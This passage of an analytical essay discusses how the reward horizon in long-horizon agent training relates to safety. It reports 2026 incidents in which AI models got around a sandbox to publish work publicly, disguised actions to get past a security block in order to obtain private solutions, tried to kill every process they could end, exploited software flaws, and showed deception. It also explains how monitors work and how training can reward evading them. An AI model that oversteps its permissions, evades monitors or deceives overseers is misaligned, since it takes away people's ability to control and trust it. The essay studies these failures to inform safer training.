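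Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and clearly specified. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks involving complex code that runs finished models.

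*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such data undermine forecasts built on METR's chart. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, an extrapolation from METR's results gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the central estimate of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks. Some real research tasks may be impossible, which would lower OpenAI's figure however good the agent was, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way alone.

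A task's messiness matters as much for interruption as its length. Real work often involves missing permissions and unclear instructions, and in each case an agent can either look for a workaround or ask someone.

### What developers disclose about training runs

Academic teams usually publish their limits on run length, as Golubev et al. and Ma et al. did. Companies that sell agents tend to say less. Cursor, for example, explains how its training passes credit through its agent's summaries, but not how many hours that credit covers.

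OpenAI says it trained one model for long-running tasks, and that such models may act on their own over "hours, days, or even weeks". It does not say how long the training runs were, when reward arrived or whether it discounted later reward. The length of a model's working sessions doesn't show how long its training runs were, because an agent can keep going for far longer than any run it trained on, as Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot did. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether training runs have stayed as short as Shah assumed when he predicted that models would mostly pursue short-term reward.

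### The model that kept trying

OpenAI described that model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). About two months earlier, it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then gave the model to a limited number of staff under monitoring.

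Earlier models that ran into a restriction stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way to act outside the closed environment, or *sandbox*, meant to contain it.

In one incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour finding a way around the restriction. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

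OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The harm was slight because the result was useful, but a private document would have been just as impossible to recall.

The incident resembles the shutdown tests with maths problems, in that two instructions conflicted and the model followed the one that let it finish. A less persistent model with the same misunderstanding would have stopped at the sandbox and told someone.

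In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem in private submissions, and it tried to obtain their solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It described this openly in its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

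After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, so that tests would match the length and conditions of real use more closely.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, having found that its models were worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who may then let the work continue.
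- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI describes none of these as shortening the credit horizon. Training a model to remember instructions probably requires long runs, because each run has to include both the instruction and a later point where the model could forget it. The penalty for breaking a rule at turn 500 could still apply to turn 500 alone. But if the agent broke the rule because its summary at turn 200 left it out, credit would have to reach back 300 turns to correct the summary.

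OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, commands on the model's machine had begun to hang, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it took effect. This looks like an ordinary repair habit applied far too broadly, and the same habit could stop a process someone was using to supervise the agent.

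OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July account. That is encouraging, but the replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about new ones.

The account fits the worry that training for long tasks teaches an agent to push past obstacles, but it can't show that the length of training was responsible. The new model was also more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI doesn't report how an equally capable model with shorter training would have behaved. An earlier model that stopped at the sandbox may have been more inclined to accept limits, or just unable to get past them.

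### Other agents at a boundary

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases involving Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and got around limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

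In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A restricted tool can look much like a broken one to an agent, and agents learn to deal with broken tools. This can also happen in short tasks, because an agent can reach a restricted page within a few turns. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had already paused some training and some cybersecurity evaluations over unauthorised actions.

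In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was expected to improve most clearly at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026).

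The longer an agent works alone, the more it needs to check back with people, but an outcome reward can easily discourage this. Asking a question takes time, and if nobody answers during training, it never helps the agent finish. Golubev and colleagues had to tell their agent not to ask questions at all. None of the coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra gives its training settings, so the link between its behavior and the credit horizon is a guess. The case does show that a developer may find a model both more independent and worse at respecting limits, and may decide not to release it for that reason.

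### Keep the horizon short where people can judge the steps

Developers have good reason to want long-horizon training, because the benefits of early steps often appear late. When Ma and colleagues discounted later reward, the success rates of their two larger models fell by 10 and 13 percentage points. The longer the task, the less credit a fixed discount leaves for early turns. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the first turn of a 500-turn run gets less than 1 per cent of the final reward. But if training credits every turn with the final result, it also credits whatever the agent did to get past a restriction.

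The best argument for a short horizon is that it removes the credit misbehaviour earns from later results, even if nobody notices the misbehaviour. When the model tried to get other systems' private solutions, training on the final result would have reinforced every step if the attempt worked and went undetected. With a one-step horizon and reward based on an overseer's approval, an early step would receive no credit for the solution it later made possible. The overseer would not have to recognise the whole plan, as long as it didn't favour the first step for some other reason.

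Rewarding each step separately requires someone to judge each step well, and agents trained with MONA in particular miss good moves that their overseer can't foresee. Splitting a job into pieces becomes less reliable as the job gets longer. If each handover between one-hour pieces has a 98 per cent chance of going well, all 26 handovers in a 27-hour job will go well 59 per cent of the time. For a job ten times as long, which the current trend would bring within reach in about a year, the figure is less than 1 per cent. Better summaries at each handover would help, but they would have to improve very quickly.

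A short horizon in the final stage of training may also do little to remove habits learned in earlier stages. A model that has already learned to treat every refusal as a problem to fix doesn't need new credit from a distant reward to do it again.

### Train on long runs, and reward stopping and asking

A developer can keep the long horizon and change what counts as success. This targets the behaviour that failed in the 2026 incidents while preserving the agent's ability to plan. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this approach. They gave a model a tool that let it complete a job by reporting an obstacle, and this cut shortcuts by about two thirds. The tool changed the task rather than the training, but a training reward could follow the same rule.

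The size of the reward is awkward to set. Suppose finishing a job earns 1, and the agent can finish for certain by a forbidden workaround. The developer's checks catch the workaround with probability d, and a caught workaround earns a penalty of c instead. On average the workaround earns

(1 − d) − dc

Reporting the obstacle has to earn more than this, or training will favor the workaround.

| Chance of catching a workaround | Penalty | Average reward for the workaround |
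|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.45 |

But reporting must also earn less than honest work on a difficult job. If the agent has a 70 per cent chance of finishing honestly, a reward of 0.8 for reporting an obstacle would teach it to give up and claim that it was stuck. With a penalty of 1 and checks that catch one workaround in five, any reward between 0.6 and 0.7 meets both conditions. If the checks catch only one in twenty, no reward does. A heavier penalty can make such a reward possible again, but it might also make the agent so cautious that it avoids legitimate repairs that resemble workarounds.

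Developers can partly avoid this problem by deliberately blocking some training tasks and rewarding a report only in those, so that quitting an ordinary task earns nothing. They still have to build enough varied obstacles for the habit of reporting to carry over to new tasks, and, as Thornley objects, an agent may still learn to avoid only the methods its trainers detect. An agent can also fail to notice that there is anything to ask about. In the contest incident, the agent had an instruction that seemed to permit the submission, so a reward for reporting blocked routes might not have been enough. Training examples with conflicting instructions would have matched that situation more closely.

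### Train on long runs, and rely on monitoring

Defenders of monitoring can point out that nobody predicted the incidents at OpenAI. The company's existing evaluations missed them, and people found them by watching the model work. A monitor can respond to behaviour whatever its cause, including a habit, a misread instruction or an aim that extends beyond the episode. A developer can also revise a monitor after an incident without losing any of the ability the model gained from long training.

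Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter monitor than OpenAI's. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue, so a false alarm disrupts the task much less.

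Even a low rate of false alarms matters in long runs. A monitor that wrongly flags one turn in a thousand will interrupt 63 per cent of thousand-turn runs at least once, if the errors are independent. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. Each such adjustment risks letting through more of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

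Monitoring also doesn't change the agent's incentives. If the same monitor operates during training, the agent gains by avoiding detection, as with an operator's halts, whether the developer scores the caught runs zero or masks them. A developer who wants a reliable check on the agent therefore needs at least one monitor whose results never affect the reward. A monitor that reacts only after an action also can't undo a public submission or a message to the wrong person.

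### Matching the response to the task

The choice depends mostly on whether a person can judge a step when the agent takes it and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Kind of task | Can a person judge each step? | Can people undo mistakes? | Most suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening studies for a literature review | Yes | Yes | Short horizon |
| Sending payments or letters to customers | Usually | Rarely | Short horizon, with approval before each action |
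| Rebuilding a company's software over several days | Partly | Mostly, from backups | Long runs, with reward for stopping and asking |
| Searching for a mathematical proof offline | Rarely | Yes | Long runs, with monitoring |
| Open-ended research with access to live systems | Rarely | Not always | No single response is enough |

Screening studies and sending letters may take days in total, but each decision is largely independent of the others, so a short horizon does little harm. In the software job, early design choices have effects much later, so a short horizon is a serious drawback. However, the agent can usually ask a colleague, and an hour's wait for an answer is short compared with several days of work. A proof search benefits most from training with a long horizon and gives an overseer the least to judge along the way. If the agent has no outside access, the worst likely result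 is wasted computing time, so developers can rely mostly on monitoring.

Research on live systems is the hard case, and it is close to what developers most want agents to do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For research on live systems, a developer would want to reward the agent for asking and also use an independent monitor, but the agent could still make errors that neither can reverse. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can reach, which works regardless of how far ahead the agent was trained to look. Anthropic did this when it cut off live internet access in its evaluations, so those evaluations no longer show how the agent behaves with that access.
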